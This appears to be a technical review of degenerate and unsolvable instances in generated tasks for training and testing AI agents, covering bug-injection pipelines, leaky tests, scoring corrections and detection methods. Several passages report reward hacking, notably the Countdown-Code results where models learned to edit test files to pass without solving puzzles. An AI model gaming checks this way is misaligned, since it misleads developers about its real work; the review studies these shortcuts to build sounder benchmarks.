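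These solve rates don't measure how many tasks are degenerate. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 70.8% of the real bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a higher share than in any of the four training sets, but this doesn't show that real bugs require less skill. The changes that introduced the accidental bugs averaged 4,376 tokens (words or pieces of words) across 4.2 files, compared with 394 tokens and 1.2 files in SWE-bench Verified, so some of their difficulty must come from the amount of altered code. A better test for degeneracy would be to try a baseline policy that runs the failing test, opens the function named in the error and repairs the oddest-looking line.

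Training results suggest that repetitive bugs do more harm than easy ones. Yang, Lieret and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to imitate 507 successful runs from each of four bug-making methods. After training on deliberate bugs, it solved 5.7% of SWE-bench Verified, against 8.6% to 9.2% for the other three methods. The rule-based bugs were among the easy ones, yet they trained the model about as well as the hardest bugs did. In another experiment, the researchers built four training sets of increasing difficulty, and the resulting models scored 12.4%, 10.8%, 13.6% and 12.2%, with no clear trend. The deliberate bugs may have produced a weaker model because so many of them contained the same mistake.

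More varied bugs seem to help. Sonwane and colleagues report that training on accidental bugs gave results about 2% better than training on deliberate ones, with roughly half as many examples. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) also aims for variety, but does so by training a model on real bug fixes, so that it learns which kinds of bugs programmers make and can reproduce them in new code.

### Clues in the files and the bug report

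Even a well-hidden bug is easy to find if something in the task points to it. When Yang, Lieret and colleagues first asked a model to insert bugs, it tended to add comments marking where they were. The researchers had to forbid such comments in the prompt, since removing them afterwards would have been complicated.

A project's history can also contain the answer, because it may include the correct code. One researcher told Barber and Denain that a model might look up later versions of a project if the developer had not set it up carefully. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) delete the history and start a new one before the agent sees the code.

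SWE-smith also leaves the failing tests in the project, where the agent can read and run them. Someone fixing a newly reported bug usually has no such test and must first work out how to reproduce the failure. For this reason, Yang, Lieret and colleagues consider the tasks unsuitable for evaluation, though developers could delete the tests before giving the project to an agent.

The bug report can reveal even more. The researchers took 600 bugs made by reversing old changes and gave each of them four kinds of report:

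- Reports built from fixed templates led to 259 successful runs. About 70% of these reports named the faulty file.
- The code and output of one failing test led to 390.
- Reports written by a language model, and the original human reports, each led to between 319 and 328.

Naming the file evidently helped less than showing what the code should do. The failing test did, and it made the task easiest.

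The researchers then fine-tuned a model on successful runs with each kind of report and tested it on the 500 real bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The model trained on language-model reports tried to reproduce the bug in 379 runs, while the model trained on failing tests tried in only 127. The second model had learned from tasks where reproduction was unnecessary, and it kept skipping that step when it would have been useful. The share of bugs solved was 7.3% against 7.7%, a difference well within the margin of error. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the training changed the model's habits, but weak evidence that skipping reproduction made it solve fewer bugs.

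*SWE-Hub* tries to prevent such leaks by having a model write the report from the user's point of view. A filter rejects any report that proposes a fix or names the altered file or function as the cause.

### Tests that require too little

Unlike tasks made by injecting a bug, tasks built around a written goal aren't guaranteed to start with a failing test. Suppose a developer writes a task that asks an agent to make a web server respond on a certain port. The developer also writes a test and confirms that the reference solution passes it. If the container already runs a server on that port, the agent can pass by doing nothing. The developer could catch this by running the test on the untouched container.

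In other tasks the starting state fails the tests, but the tests cover only part of the goal. Suppose the instruction is to write a script that compresses log files older than a week, and the only test is whether the script exists, so an empty file passes. Because the output is wrong, this is a fault in the verifier rather than a degenerate instance in the strict sense. The agent still gets the same reward for avoiding the work.

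Partial credit can create smaller versions of both problems. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on terminal tasks whose verifiers report each check separately, and rewarded it for the number of checks passed. If two of a task's six checks only confirm that existing files are still there, an agent that does nothing passes both. The researchers recognise that an agent could collect such reward without earning it, so they filtered out tasks with weak verifiers and watched for runs that grew suspiciously long.

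Weak tests also affect which bugs become tasks. If a project's tests miss a subtle bug, the acceptance rule discards it as harmless. *SWE-Hub* notes that the most severe and subtle bugs may therefore be the hardest to include. It suggests having a model write a new test that fails on the damaged code and passes on the original.

### Instructions that leave nothing to decide

Tool-use tasks can be trivial even when the tests are sound. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write the steps that someone in a particular job would take to handle a problem. For a failing website, the steps might be to check the logs, inspect the database and restore the previous version. An instruction based directly on those steps tells the agent what to do at every point, so the agent can succeed by following them without diagnosing anything.

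Lyu and colleagues also show mathematically why an agent soon stops learning from such tasks. Reinforcement learning makes an action more likely in proportion to its *advantage* A, the amount by which its return exceeds the average at that step. They bound the expected change to the model at each step:

size of expected change ≤ √(E‖∇ log π‖²) × √(Var A)

Here ∇ log π is the direction to move the model's weights to make the chosen action more likely, and Var A is the variance of the advantage across the agent's possible choices. If the agent does nearly the same thing every time, Var A is close to zero, and so is the expected change. The bound applies once the agent follows the list reliably, and until then the agent learns mainly to follow lists.

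To fix this, they rewrite the instruction so that it mentions only the symptom, such as errors on a checkout page. A second language model plays the user and is given the details, such as the company having just released a new version, which it reveals if the agent asks. The reward is the average of the share of subgoals the agent completed and the share of required questions it asked, but it drops to zero if the agent does something forbidden.

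Withholding information from the agent removes one shortcut but could introduce another. If every tool-use task is missing information the agent needs, asking questions always helps, and the agent may learn to ask even when it already has everything it needs. Including some fully specified tasks of the same kind would discourage that.

### What developers discard

Practitioners regard this sort of quality control as their main difficulty. A founder of a company that builds training tasks told Barber and Denain that finding experts is fairly easy, while managing them and checking their work is hard. An AI researcher worried that contractors might just be using language models. One lab researcher complained that hastily built copies of websites had too many bugs to be useful. Barber and Denain also cite an estimate by Mechanize, which builds such tasks, of about $2,400 in computing per task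 during training, more than most tasks cost to buy. These opinions come from a small group, many of whom sell tasks, but the published pipelines also show heavy losses.

The largest audit is in *T1*. Yang, Shi and colleagues drew on the terminal tasks that Li, Shi and colleagues had generated, all of which already had a working reference solution. A language model scored the tasks on eight dimensions, giving the most weight to whether the verifier matches the instruction. At the first attempt, it accepted 5,902 of the 15,000 tasks (39%), marked 3,251 as borderline and rejected 5,847.

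The grounds for outright rejection included leaked tests and shortcuts to the solution, which make a task trivial. They also included weak verifiers and hidden requirements, and hidden requirements make a task unfairly hard. The counts combine all of these, so they don't measure how often tasks were trivial. A trivial task could also pass, because training value made up just 10% of the score and was the only dimension without a minimum.

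The researchers then rewrote the instructions of 6,875 tasks and audited them again. That is over twice the number of borderline tasks, so many of the rewritten tasks must have come from the other groups. Rewriting an instruction can add a missing requirement or take out a hint, but it cannot strengthen a test or remove an answer from a file. The final training set also has 15,000 tasks, so it is unclear how many of the rejected tasks the team dropped permanently.

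In *Meta-Task*, Pan, He and colleagues (2026) come closer to counting trivial tasks. They had an agent create about 15,000 terminal tasks inside a real container, then recorded 14,040 attempts by a strong model, of which 5,004 passed. A language-model judge removed 1,783 of the passing attempts (36%) because comments in the code gave hints, the solution had leaked, or the run was too short to teach anything. Some of the short runs may have been efficient solutions to reasonable tasks, so 36% is probably an overestimate.

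Pan and colleagues judged attempts rather than tasks because a judge that reads only the task files raises false alarms and misses real problems. But their method catches a leaked answer only if the strong model used it. Other leaks stay in the task, which doesn't matter for imitation but could matter if someone later uses the task for reinforcement learning.

Filtering can also remove many tasks for reasons unrelated to triviality. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated small machine-learning competitions, such as classifying road damage in blurred pictures. Of 1,200 planned tasks, 1,119 had a data-generating program that ran, and 1,106 of those also had a working scorer. The last check, which left 912 tasks, required the median, bronze, silver and gold score thresholds to be in the right order and the gold threshold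 to beat random predictions.

This check doesn't exclude every trivial task, because only the gold threshold has to beat random predictions. A random submission might still exceed the lower thresholds and earn part of the reward, though this should be uncommon because the thresholds come from models trained on the data. Zhou and colleagues also compared four language models on 64 tasks, and the strongest won 93% of its pairings, which would be impossible if most of the tasks were trivial.

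| Pipeline | Before | After | Trivial tasks it removed | Other defects it removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 100,074 bugs | 50,137 | none | no test broke |
| T1, first audit | 15,000 tasks | 5,902 | leaked tests, solution shortcuts | hidden requirements, weak verifiers |
| Meta-Task | 5,004 passing runs | 3,221 | hints, leaked solutions, very short runs | none at this stage |
| Machine-learning sandbox | 1,200 tasks | 912 | none | programs that failed, thresholds out of order |

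### Training the generator

A fixed set of tasks also becomes too easy as the agent improves. Common training methods compare several attempts at the same task, and the agent learns nothing from the comparison if all of them succeed or all fail. Several people told Barber and Denain that they want at least 2% to 3% of attempts to succeed, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the agent solves it about 70% of the time.

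Some developers therefore train the generator along with the agent. In Absolute Zero, a 2025 system, one language model proposes coding tasks and solves them. As a proposer, it earns nothing for a task that the solver always or never solves. Otherwise it earns 1 − s, where s is the share of successful attempts, so it earns the most for tasks that are hard but possible.

The solve rate that pays best depends on the number of attempts. If the solver's true chance of success is p and it makes n attempts, the proposer's expected reward is

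(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The first term favours hard tasks, and the second subtracts the reward lost when every attempt fails. With eight attempts, the reward peaks at 0.65, when the solve rate is about 26%. For a task the solver gets right 95% of the time, the reward is only 0.05.

Wei and colleagues adapted this reward for bugs in real software. A bug that fails their validity checks earns −1, and a valid bug that the solver always or never fixes earns −0.8, which is only slightly better. Any other bug earns 1 − 1.8s, where s is the solve rate. For valid bugs, this is Absolute Zero's reward multiplied by 1.8, minus 0.8, so the best solve rate is the same.

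A proposer rewarded only for validity would have a strong incentive to create trivial bugs, since the safest way to break a test is a tiny edit. Rewarding low solve rates counters this, but a solve rate measures how often the solver fails, not why. If a test accepts only one of four equally plausible error messages, and nothing in the task indicates which, the solver will guess right a quarter of the time. With eight attempts, that is almost exactly the solve rate that earns the highest reward. Because there is no skill to learn, the solve rate never rises and the proposer can keep earning that reward. A one-line slip in a huge project can also have a low solve rate at first because it is hard to find, but its reward should fall as the solver gets better at searching.

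The evidence suggests that the reward alone doesn't prevent trivial bugs. When Wei and colleagues simply asked the proposer for bugs, it mostly made superficial one-line changes that taught the solver little. They got better results by telling it to remove substantial pieces of code or to reverse past changes. They also required a minimum number of altered files and failing tests, and restored the altered files one at a time to check that each contributed to the bug. The reward did not correct the collapse into one-line changes, which may reflect the model's initial habits more than a drift during training.

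With these additions, the model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro, and it stayed ahead of a version trained on human bug reports and tests. It also did better than a model trained only to repair bugs from earlier rounds, so a generator that kept changing had some benefit. The solver also produced new bugs, because its failed repairs became the starting point for further tasks.

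### Shortcuts in fine-tuning data

Developers often fine-tune a model on a stronger model's successful runs before starting reinforcement learning. If they select runs only by whether the tests passed, they also keep runs that passed by taking a shortcut. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) measures the effect of training on a small number of these shortcut runs.

One study uses an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 22 from 3, 5 and 7 as 3 × 5 + 7. The model can edit both the puzzle file and the test file, so it can pass without solving the puzzle. This is a verifier problem rather than a degenerate instance. The researchers can always check the arithmetic separately, so they know exactly how often a model takes the shortcut.

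OpenAI's o4-mini produced about 16,000 runs, of which the 15,599 that passed were kept. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, used a shortcut, usually after o4-mini had failed to find a solution.

Without fine-tuning, only two of eight models learned to take shortcuts during reinforcement learning, and the rest got better at the puzzles. The researchers then fine-tuned the models that had not learned shortcuts and repeated the reinforcement learning. These models took almost no shortcuts at first, but most began taking them within 100 training steps. Qwen2.5-7B took one in 96% of its final test runs and got worse at solving the puzzles properly. Llama 3.1 8B hardly ever took a shortcut even after fine-tuning, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

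This comparison changed two things at once, since the fine-tuned models had seen thousands of honest runs as well as the shortcuts. In a second experiment, which isolates the effect of the shortcuts better, Khalifa and colleagues fixed the fine-tuning set at 2,000 runs and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them shortcuts. Three small models all picked up the habit more slowly at 5% than at the higher shares. Llama 3.2 3B reached a shortcut rate of about 80% at every share, compared with less than 20% after the first experiment. The 5% set contained only 100 shortcuts, fewer than the roughly 190 in the first experiment, so for this model the proportion seems to matter more than the number.

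The habit also spread to ordinary programming problems. Khalifa and colleagues did not test whether honest runs on degenerate tasks have a similar effect. Such runs may be harder to catch because their answers are correct and pass a check of the final result. SWE-smith's model that stopped reproducing bugs is a mild example, because every run it was trained on had fixed the bug properly.

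## How far do degenerate instances distort test scores?

Degenerate instances inflate the scores of weak agents most, and if there are enough of these instances, an agent that relies on a shortcut can outscore a more skilled one. Unsolvable instances lower scores instead, as in a widely reported 2025 study where models received zeros on puzzles that had no solution. Better scoring rules can limit both distortions, but each has a drawback, and none of the rules covered here exposes a shortcut that works on every instance a generator makes.

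### How much a score rises

Suppose a fraction d of a test's instances are degenerate and an agent solves all of them. If it also solves a fraction a of the other instances, its score is

S = d + (1 − d)a.

If a fraction d of the test instances are degenerate, an agent that solves all of them and a fraction a of the others gets a score that is higher than a by d(1 − a), so weak agents gain the most. When 20% of the instances are degenerate, an agent that solves none of the others scores 20%, one that solves half scores 60%, and one that solves 90% scores 92%. The gaps between agents are also multiplied by 1 − d, so in this example a ten-point difference in a becomes an eight-point difference in the score.

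Rearranging the formula recovers the agent's success rate on the other instances:

a = (S − d)/(1 − d).

A score of 60% on this test corresponds to 50% on the instances that require the skill. Correcting for degenerate instances also magnifies sampling error. If 40% of instances are degenerate, an error of one percentage point in the overall score becomes an error of about 1.7 points in the estimated score on the instances that require the skill.

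The formula assumes that the agent solves every degenerate instance, but a skilled agent may fail some by making careless mistakes or looking for a complication that isn't there. If it solves a fraction g of the degenerate instances, its score is dg + (1 − d)a. The total score alone can't determine both g and a, so the developer has to label the degenerate instances and score them separately from the rest.

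### When the shortcut agent wins

Suppose a skilled agent solves 70% of the degenerate instances and 55% of the others, while a shortcut agent solves 100% and 40%. Their scores are

skilled agent: 0.70d + 0.55(1 − d) = 0.55 + 0.15d

shortcut agent: d + 0.40(1 − d) = 0.40 + 0.60d.

These are equal when 0.45d = 0.15, so the shortcut agent wins once more than a third of the test is degenerate.

| Degenerate share of the test | Skilled agent | Shortcut agent |
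|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55% | 40% |
| 20% | 58% | 52% |
| 33.3% | 60% | 60% |
| 40% | 61% | 64% |
| 60% | 64% | 76% |

On an empty 5×5 grid with a randomly placed agent and goal, the agent can solve a third of instances without turning, so a share that large is not extreme.

The correction formula does not restore the right order, because applying the same increasing formula to both totals can never change which agent is ahead. At a degenerate share of 40%, it converts the shortcut agent's 64% to 40%, which is correct. But it converts the skilled agent's 61% to 35%, 20 points too low, because that agent did not solve all the degenerate instances.

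### Doing nothing in τ-bench

Zhu and colleagues tested a silent agent on τ-bench, a customer-service test. It scored 38% on the airline section by passing the tasks with requests an agent should refuse, while a GPT-4o agent scored 35%. Only 6% of the retail tasks contain such requests. τ-bench's tasks did not come from a purely procedural generator, so these results illustrate the effect on scores, not how often generators produce degenerate tasks.

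Putting the GPT-4o agent's score into the correction formula gives (0.35 − 0.38)/0.62, or about −5%. A success rate can't be negative, so this agent must have failed some of the tasks that a silent agent passes, perhaps by making changes it should have refused. Its score implies that it solved between 0% and 56% of the other tasks, with 0% if all its passes were on tasks a silent agent passes and 56% if none were.

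Zhu and colleagues say the flaw inflates performance estimates by 38%, but only an agent that can't solve any of the other tasks gains that much. An agent that solves 80% of them gains at most 7.6 points.

They also built an agent that replies with the entire database and scores 40%. The extra two points come from tasks where the verifier only checks whether the reply contains certain text. The flaw in these tasks is a lenient verifier rather than a degenerate instance, but it inflates the total in the same way.

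### Straight lines in Habitat

An older example comes from *Habitat*, a simulator in which virtual robots move through 3D scans of real buildings. Savva, Kadian and colleagues (2019) generated navigation tasks by choosing a random start and a goal on the same floor. The robot always knows the goal's position relative to its own. It can turn by 10 degrees, move forward 25 cm or stop, and it succeeds if it stops within 20 cm of the goal. If nothing blocks the straight line to the goal, the robot doesn't need to find a route.

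"Habitat: A Platform for Embodied AI Research" measures how much route-finding a task involves by dividing the length of the shortest walkable path by the straight-line distance. In Gibson, one of its two collections of buildings, 37% of the generated tasks had a ratio between 1 and 1.1. Discarding most of these reduced the share to 10%. The paper reports that all its metrics looked inflated without this filter, but not by how much.

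The table shows success rates on the filtered tasks. Matterport3D, the other collection, has larger buildings. The goal follower uses a fixed rule of turning towards the goal and walking. The other three agents learned by reinforcement learning.

| Agent | Gibson | Matterport3D |
|---|---|---|
| Goal follower | 23% | 12% |
| Trained, no vision | 62% | 35% |
| Trained, colour camera | 64% | 42% |
| Trained, depth sensor | 89% | 69% |

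The score formula gives a rough estimate of the missing figure if we assume that the trained agents solve every near-straight task. Raising the share of such tasks from 10% to 37% would then lift the agent without vision from 62% to about 73% on Gibson, and the agent with a depth sensor from 89% to about 92%. The gap between them would shrink from 27 points to about 19.

This is only an estimate, because a ratio near 1 does not always mean a task is degenerate. If the goal is 10 metres away and the shortest path is 11 metres, the ratio is 1.1, but the path may bend more than two metres to one side to get around a wall. Some tasks above the threshold are also easier than their ratios suggest. The goal follower solved 23% of the Gibson tasks, although only about 10% had nearly straight paths, perhaps because agents in Habitat can slide along walls they hit. A later dataset, *Instance-Specific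 Image Goal Navigation* (2022), set the threshold at 1.05.

On Gibson, the agent with a colour camera scored 64%, only two points more than the agent without vision. The agent without vision relied on its position and on bumping into things, and Savva and colleagues observed that it tended to follow walls. The camera agent's score is therefore weak evidence that it navigated by sight.

Habitat's main metric gives partial credit for inefficient routes by multiplying each success by the ratio of the shortest path's length to the length of the path taken. This lowers the score of the agent without vision, which follows walls, from 62% to 42%. The goal follower stays at 23%, because when walking straight to the goal works, it is usually close to the shortest route. The metric therefore doesn't penalize the shortcut that near-straight tasks allow.

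### Testing on new instances

Developers usually test agents on instances outside the training set. In Procgen, Cobbe and colleagues recommend training on 500 levels of a game and testing on its full range of levels. This exposes agents that have memorized routes.

Testing on new seeds from the training generator can't expose a shortcut that works on every seed, such as running to the end of each CoinRun level. If a shortcut succeeds on a fraction q of the generator's instances, its expected score is q on both the training and test sets, and a larger test set only measures q more precisely.

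A hand-designed or deliberately shifted test changes which instances the agent meets. For Habitat, *Learning to Explore using Active Neural SLAM* (2020) describes a harder set in which the shortest path to the goal is always at least twice the straight-line distance. The average ratio is 2.52, compared with 1.37 in the standard validation set. Another set contains only goals whose shortest path is longer than 10 metres. Keeping the two sets separate is useful because a distant goal across an open hall requires no route-finding.

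Testing agents in a different set of environments reveals only the shortcuts that stop working there. When Savva and colleagues tested agents on whichever of two building collections the agents had not trained in, those without vision lost the least performance. Wall-following probably still worked because both collections have walls.

A lower score on a shifted test also doesn't prove that an agent used a shortcut, since the new instances may be harder. On the efficiency-weighted metric, depth-sensor agents trained in Gibson fell from 79% in Gibson to 68% in Matterport3D. But agents trained in Matterport3D scored only 54% there, so the drop is better evidence that Matterport3D's buildings are harder than that the Gibson agents used a shortcut.

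Hand-designed levels also depend on what their designers thought to include. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) argue in *No Regrets* that such levels are arbitrary and don't represent general performance. In a standard maze environment, most of the training methods they compared did about equally well on hand-designed mazes, but one method was clearly better when they tested each agent on the random mazes it found hardest.

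### Puzzles with no solution

Unsolvable instances lower scores. If a fraction u of a test is unsolvable and the agent solves every degenerate instance, its score is

S = d + (1 − d − u)a,

which can never exceed 1 − u. The two kinds of fault can also cancel out. If 20% of the instances are degenerate, 20% are unsolvable and the agent solves half of the rest, it scores 50%, exactly as it would on a sound test.

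Instances can become unsolvable after a test is published. In OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer tasks, Zhu and colleagues found that changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section. They put the resulting underestimate at 28 percentage points, which is the share of tasks that broke and so the most any agent could lose.

A fixed share of unsolvable instances lowers every score but doesn't change which agent is ahead. Scores are more misleading when that share grows with the variable under study. This happened in *The Illusion of Thinking*, an Apple study by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025). They tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles of adjustable size. Accuracy fell to nearly zero above a certain size in each puzzle, and the models wrote less working as the puzzles neared that size. Shojaee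 and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

One of the puzzles was River Crossing, in which n actors and their n talent agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there. The boat held two people for puzzles with two or three pairs, and three people for anything larger. With a three-person boat, no puzzle with six or more pairs has a solution. Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the study had marked models as failing these impossible puzzles.

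*River Crossing Problems* (2018) had already proved the limit for the older missionaries and cannibals puzzle, in which cannibals must never outnumber missionaries wherever there are missionaries. The proof also applies to the actors' puzzle. An actor can be with a talent agent only if the actor's own agent is there too, so actors can't outnumber agents wherever there are agents. Any solution to the actors' puzzle would therefore also solve the missionaries' puzzle, which has no solution at these sizes.

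A computer could have checked solvability in a moment by following every legal move from the starting position. With six pairs, each of the 12 people and the boat can be on either bank, which gives 2¹³ = 8,192 arrangements. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) did take these limits into account when it generated its own River Crossing puzzles, and used a four-seat boat for the larger sizes.

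Lawsen also criticized the study's use of Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of n disks between pegs in at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Models sometimes cut a long list of moves short on purpose, and they did very well when Lawsen asked for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle. This evidence is weaker than the River Crossing objection, which rests on a proof and doesn't depend on the Tower of Hanoi results. Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics, and a model could recall the program, a standard programming exercise. Lawsen's own corrected calculation also shows that most models failed well before they would have run out of space.

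### What survives of Apple's claim?

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues limited their River Crossing analysis to fewer than six pairs. They argued that their main finding still held because the models mostly failed from three pairs upward, and the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) then tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on solvable puzzles only, with ten attempts at each setting. Gemini had little trouble with two or three pairs in a two-seat boat, so the early failures in the Apple study do not apply to reasoning models in general. It struggled most with four and five pairs in a three-seat boat.

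Gemini also reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. The fourth seat, added to make the larger puzzles solvable, also makes them trivial. Two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and the same two steps can repeat until everyone is across. Every actor stays with their own agent throughout, and 100 pairs need 197 crossings. If the target skill is searching for a safe sequence, all the four-seat puzzles are degenerate, because this routine solves them without any search. Shojaee and colleagues similarly say in their reply that a four-seat boat makes the puzzle less suitable for testing planning.

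Tower of Hanoi supports the original claim better. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, so that answer length would not matter, and it still failed consistently with about eight disks or more. Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks, which take 255 moves, the models typically made their first mistake around move 40.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on individual moves probably got worse as the puzzles grew. A first mistake around move 40 suggests an error rate of about 2.5% per move. If that rate were constant, the model would complete the 31-move puzzle with five disks less than half the time, but it solved that puzzle almost perfectly.

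*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle and also reports sharp drops in accuracy above certain puzzle sizes. Its definition of River Crossing does not state which combinations of pairs and seats are solvable, although its definition of a water-measuring puzzle includes a solvability condition.

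The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of the original claim, that several models from 2025 failed solvable puzzles even when they had enough room to write out the answer. The River Crossing results for six or more pairs are no evidence of this. Gemini's results also show that the size of a River Crossing puzzle is a poor measure of its difficulty.

### Reporting baseline scores

The simplest safeguard is to publish baseline policies' scores next to the agents' scores. On τ-bench, readers could then see that the GPT-4o agent scored 35%, lower than the silent agent's 38%. Zhu and colleagues include baseline comparisons in their checklist for test developers, and none of the ten tests they assessed met all of the checklist's reporting criteria.

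Cobbe and colleagues build a baseline into Procgen's scores. For each game, they train a policy that can't see the screen and call its average reward R_min. They then convert an agent's reward R to

(R − R_min)/(R_max − R_min),

where R_max is roughly the highest reward possible. In CoinRun, the policy that sees nothing earns 5 out of 10, so it reaches the coin about half the time. An agent that earns 7.5 gets a normalized score of 0.5. This is the correction formula from earlier in the section with a degenerate share of 50%.

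The correction requires training one more policy for each game, which takes about 24 GPU-hours at Procgen's standard training length. It also corrects only for what that baseline can earn. A policy that avoids hazards but ignores the coin might complete 98% of ordinary CoinRun levels and would still have a normalized score of 0.96. The result therefore depends on the choice of baselines, which the next section covers.

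A developer can instead leave out every instance that a baseline solves. This makes the test smaller and its results less precise. If this removes 40 of 100 tasks, the standard error for an agent that solves half the tasks rises from 5 points to about 6.5.

### Averaging over the worst levels

Rutherford and colleagues, who also introduce a training method called Sampling for Learnability, score each agent on the levels where it does worst. They generate 10,000 random solvable levels and let the agent attempt each one ten times. They then rerun the agent on the α% of levels with the lowest success rates and report its average success in the new attempts.

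The second round is necessary because some levels look hard by chance. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on every level. In ten attempts per level, it will succeed six times or fewer on just over 1% of the levels, so its success rate on the worst 1% will seem to be about 58%. If it attempted those levels again, its success rate would return to about 90%.

The rule helps because levels that an agent solves easily, including degenerate ones, drop out of its score. If 40% of the levels are degenerate and the skilled and shortcut agents from the earlier example each have the same chance of success on every level within a group, the worst 60% of levels for both agents are the ones that require the skill. The skilled agent scores 55% on these levels and the shortcut agent scores 40%, so the skilled agent ranks higher.

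The rule works less well if each agent always solves some levels and always fails others. The skilled agent then fails 39% of all levels and the shortcut agent 36%. On their worst 60% of levels, the skilled agent scores 35% and the shortcut agent 40%, so the shortcut agent stays ahead. The rule also doesn't help if every level is degenerate, as in CoinRun, because the worst levels then allow the shortcut too.

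The main drawback is the number of attempts, which is 100,000 for each trained agent before the second round. Rutherford and colleagues could make that many because their simulators run thousands in parallel. For a language-model agent that costs ten cents per attempt, the first round alone would cost $10,000.

The method also requires a solvability check, because if 10% of the levels were unsolvable, every agent would score zero on its worst 10%. Since each agent has its own worst levels, two agents' scores may come from entirely different levels.

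### Taking the minimum over seeds

A stricter rule is to score a policy by its worst result. Gumin, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search*, where they search for short programs that play 14 simple games. They run each program on 5 to 50 random seeds, depending on the game, and keep its lowest score, so a lucky starting position on one seed doesn't raise the result.

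The rule also saves computation during the search. Once a program scores below the best minimum found so far on one seed, it can't win, so the search can skip the remaining seeds. Gumin and colleagues tried the hardest seeds first and needed only 1.07 runs per program on average.

The disadvantage is that a single result decides the score. In the game MouseCats, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning averaged 3,031 points, but its minimum was 595. The best program had a minimum of 1,572, so it won under this rule. Gumin and colleagues give an average only for the network, so it is unclear which would do better in a typical game.

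Minimum scores also tend to fall as the number of seeds rises, so a minimum over 5 seeds is not comparable with one over 50. They are least useful when each attempt simply passes or fails. An agent that fails only 2% of levels has a 64% chance of failing at least one of 50, and it would then get the same minimum score as an agent that fails them all.

Unsolvable levels distort scores even more here than under the worst-α% rule, because a single one ruins every policy's score. Gumin and colleagues therefore designed their generators to avoid unwinnable levels. Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99% of the levels in each Procgen game are solvable, which is adequate for an average. But if 1% were unsolvable, a sample of 50 levels would have about a 39% chance of including at least one.

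## How can degenerate instances be detected?

The most direct way to find degenerate instances is to run a simple policy that lacks the target skill and see which instances it solves. Developers can also solve instances exactly, delete part of an instance to see whether the answer changes, filter instances with a trained agent, feed the verifier wrong outputs, or have a language model inspect the tasks. Each method misses faults that another catches, so they work best in combination, though none finds a shortcut that nobody has thought to test for.

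### Running baseline policies

XLand, DeepMind's generator of simulated 3D worlds and games, gives the player one point for every time step in which the player's goal holds, up to 900. If the goal is to be near a purple sphere and the player happens to start beside it, standing still earns every point. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, screened each candidate task by running two policies on it for ten episodes each. One was the agent in training, and the other was a control policy that picked actions at random. They used the task for training only if it met three criteria:

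1. The agent rarely gets a high score, so it still has something to learn.
2. The agent usually beats the control policy by a set margin, so the task isn't hopelessly hard.
3. The control policy's average score is below a set limit.

The thresholds changed during training, but the paper gives examples. Criterion 1 might reject a task if the agent scores more than 450 points even once. Criterion 2 might require the agent to beat random play by more than 2 points in all ten episodes, and criterion 3 might reject a task if random play averages 5 points or more. Ten episodes are a small sample for rules this strict. An agent that beats random play by more than 2 points in 80% of episodes would do so in all ten only about 11% of the time.

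Only the third criterion tests for degeneracy, and random play is a weak baseline. In a large world, a random walker rarely reaches a visible sphere, but a policy that heads for the nearest visible object reaches it quickly. If the target skill is searching for hidden objects, the developer should run that policy too.

In Kinetix, which generates physics puzzles, Matthews and colleagues use an even simpler baseline. The agent has to make a green shape touch a blue one by switching motors and thrusters on and off, and the generator rejects any level that is solved when everything stays off. The simulation is deterministic, so one run is enough to check a level. The check misses levels that an agent can solve by running every motor at full power, which would be an obvious baseline to add. It also does not detect unsolvable levels, which Matthews and colleagues consider largely intractable to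 identify.

Comparing an agent with a do-nothing policy doesn't always remove degenerate tasks. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes a later XLand agent whose task filter rejects tasks where the do-nothing policy scores more than 1.1 times the length of the trial. If a player can earn at most one point per time step, as in the original XLand, no policy can exceed that limit and the criterion never rejects anything. Another criterion requires the agent's scores to differ from those of the do-nothing policy, but a task can meet it if the agent does *worse* in at least three of ten episodes. The filter can therefore accept a task that standing still would solve, if the agent's own actions often lower its score. Accepting such a task makes sense for training, since the agent has something to learn from it, but passing the filter is no evidence that a task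 requires skill.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes two checks for terminal tasks, each run five times. A script that does nothing must score 0 every time, and the reference solution must score 1 every time. The first check catches a task whose container already runs the server the agent is supposed to start. The second catches tasks whose own solution doesn't work. Repeating the checks can also expose unreliable verifiers, but it reliably catches only fairly bad ones. A verifier that wrongly passes an untouched container 10% of the time would still return 0 on all five do-nothing attempts 59% of the time.

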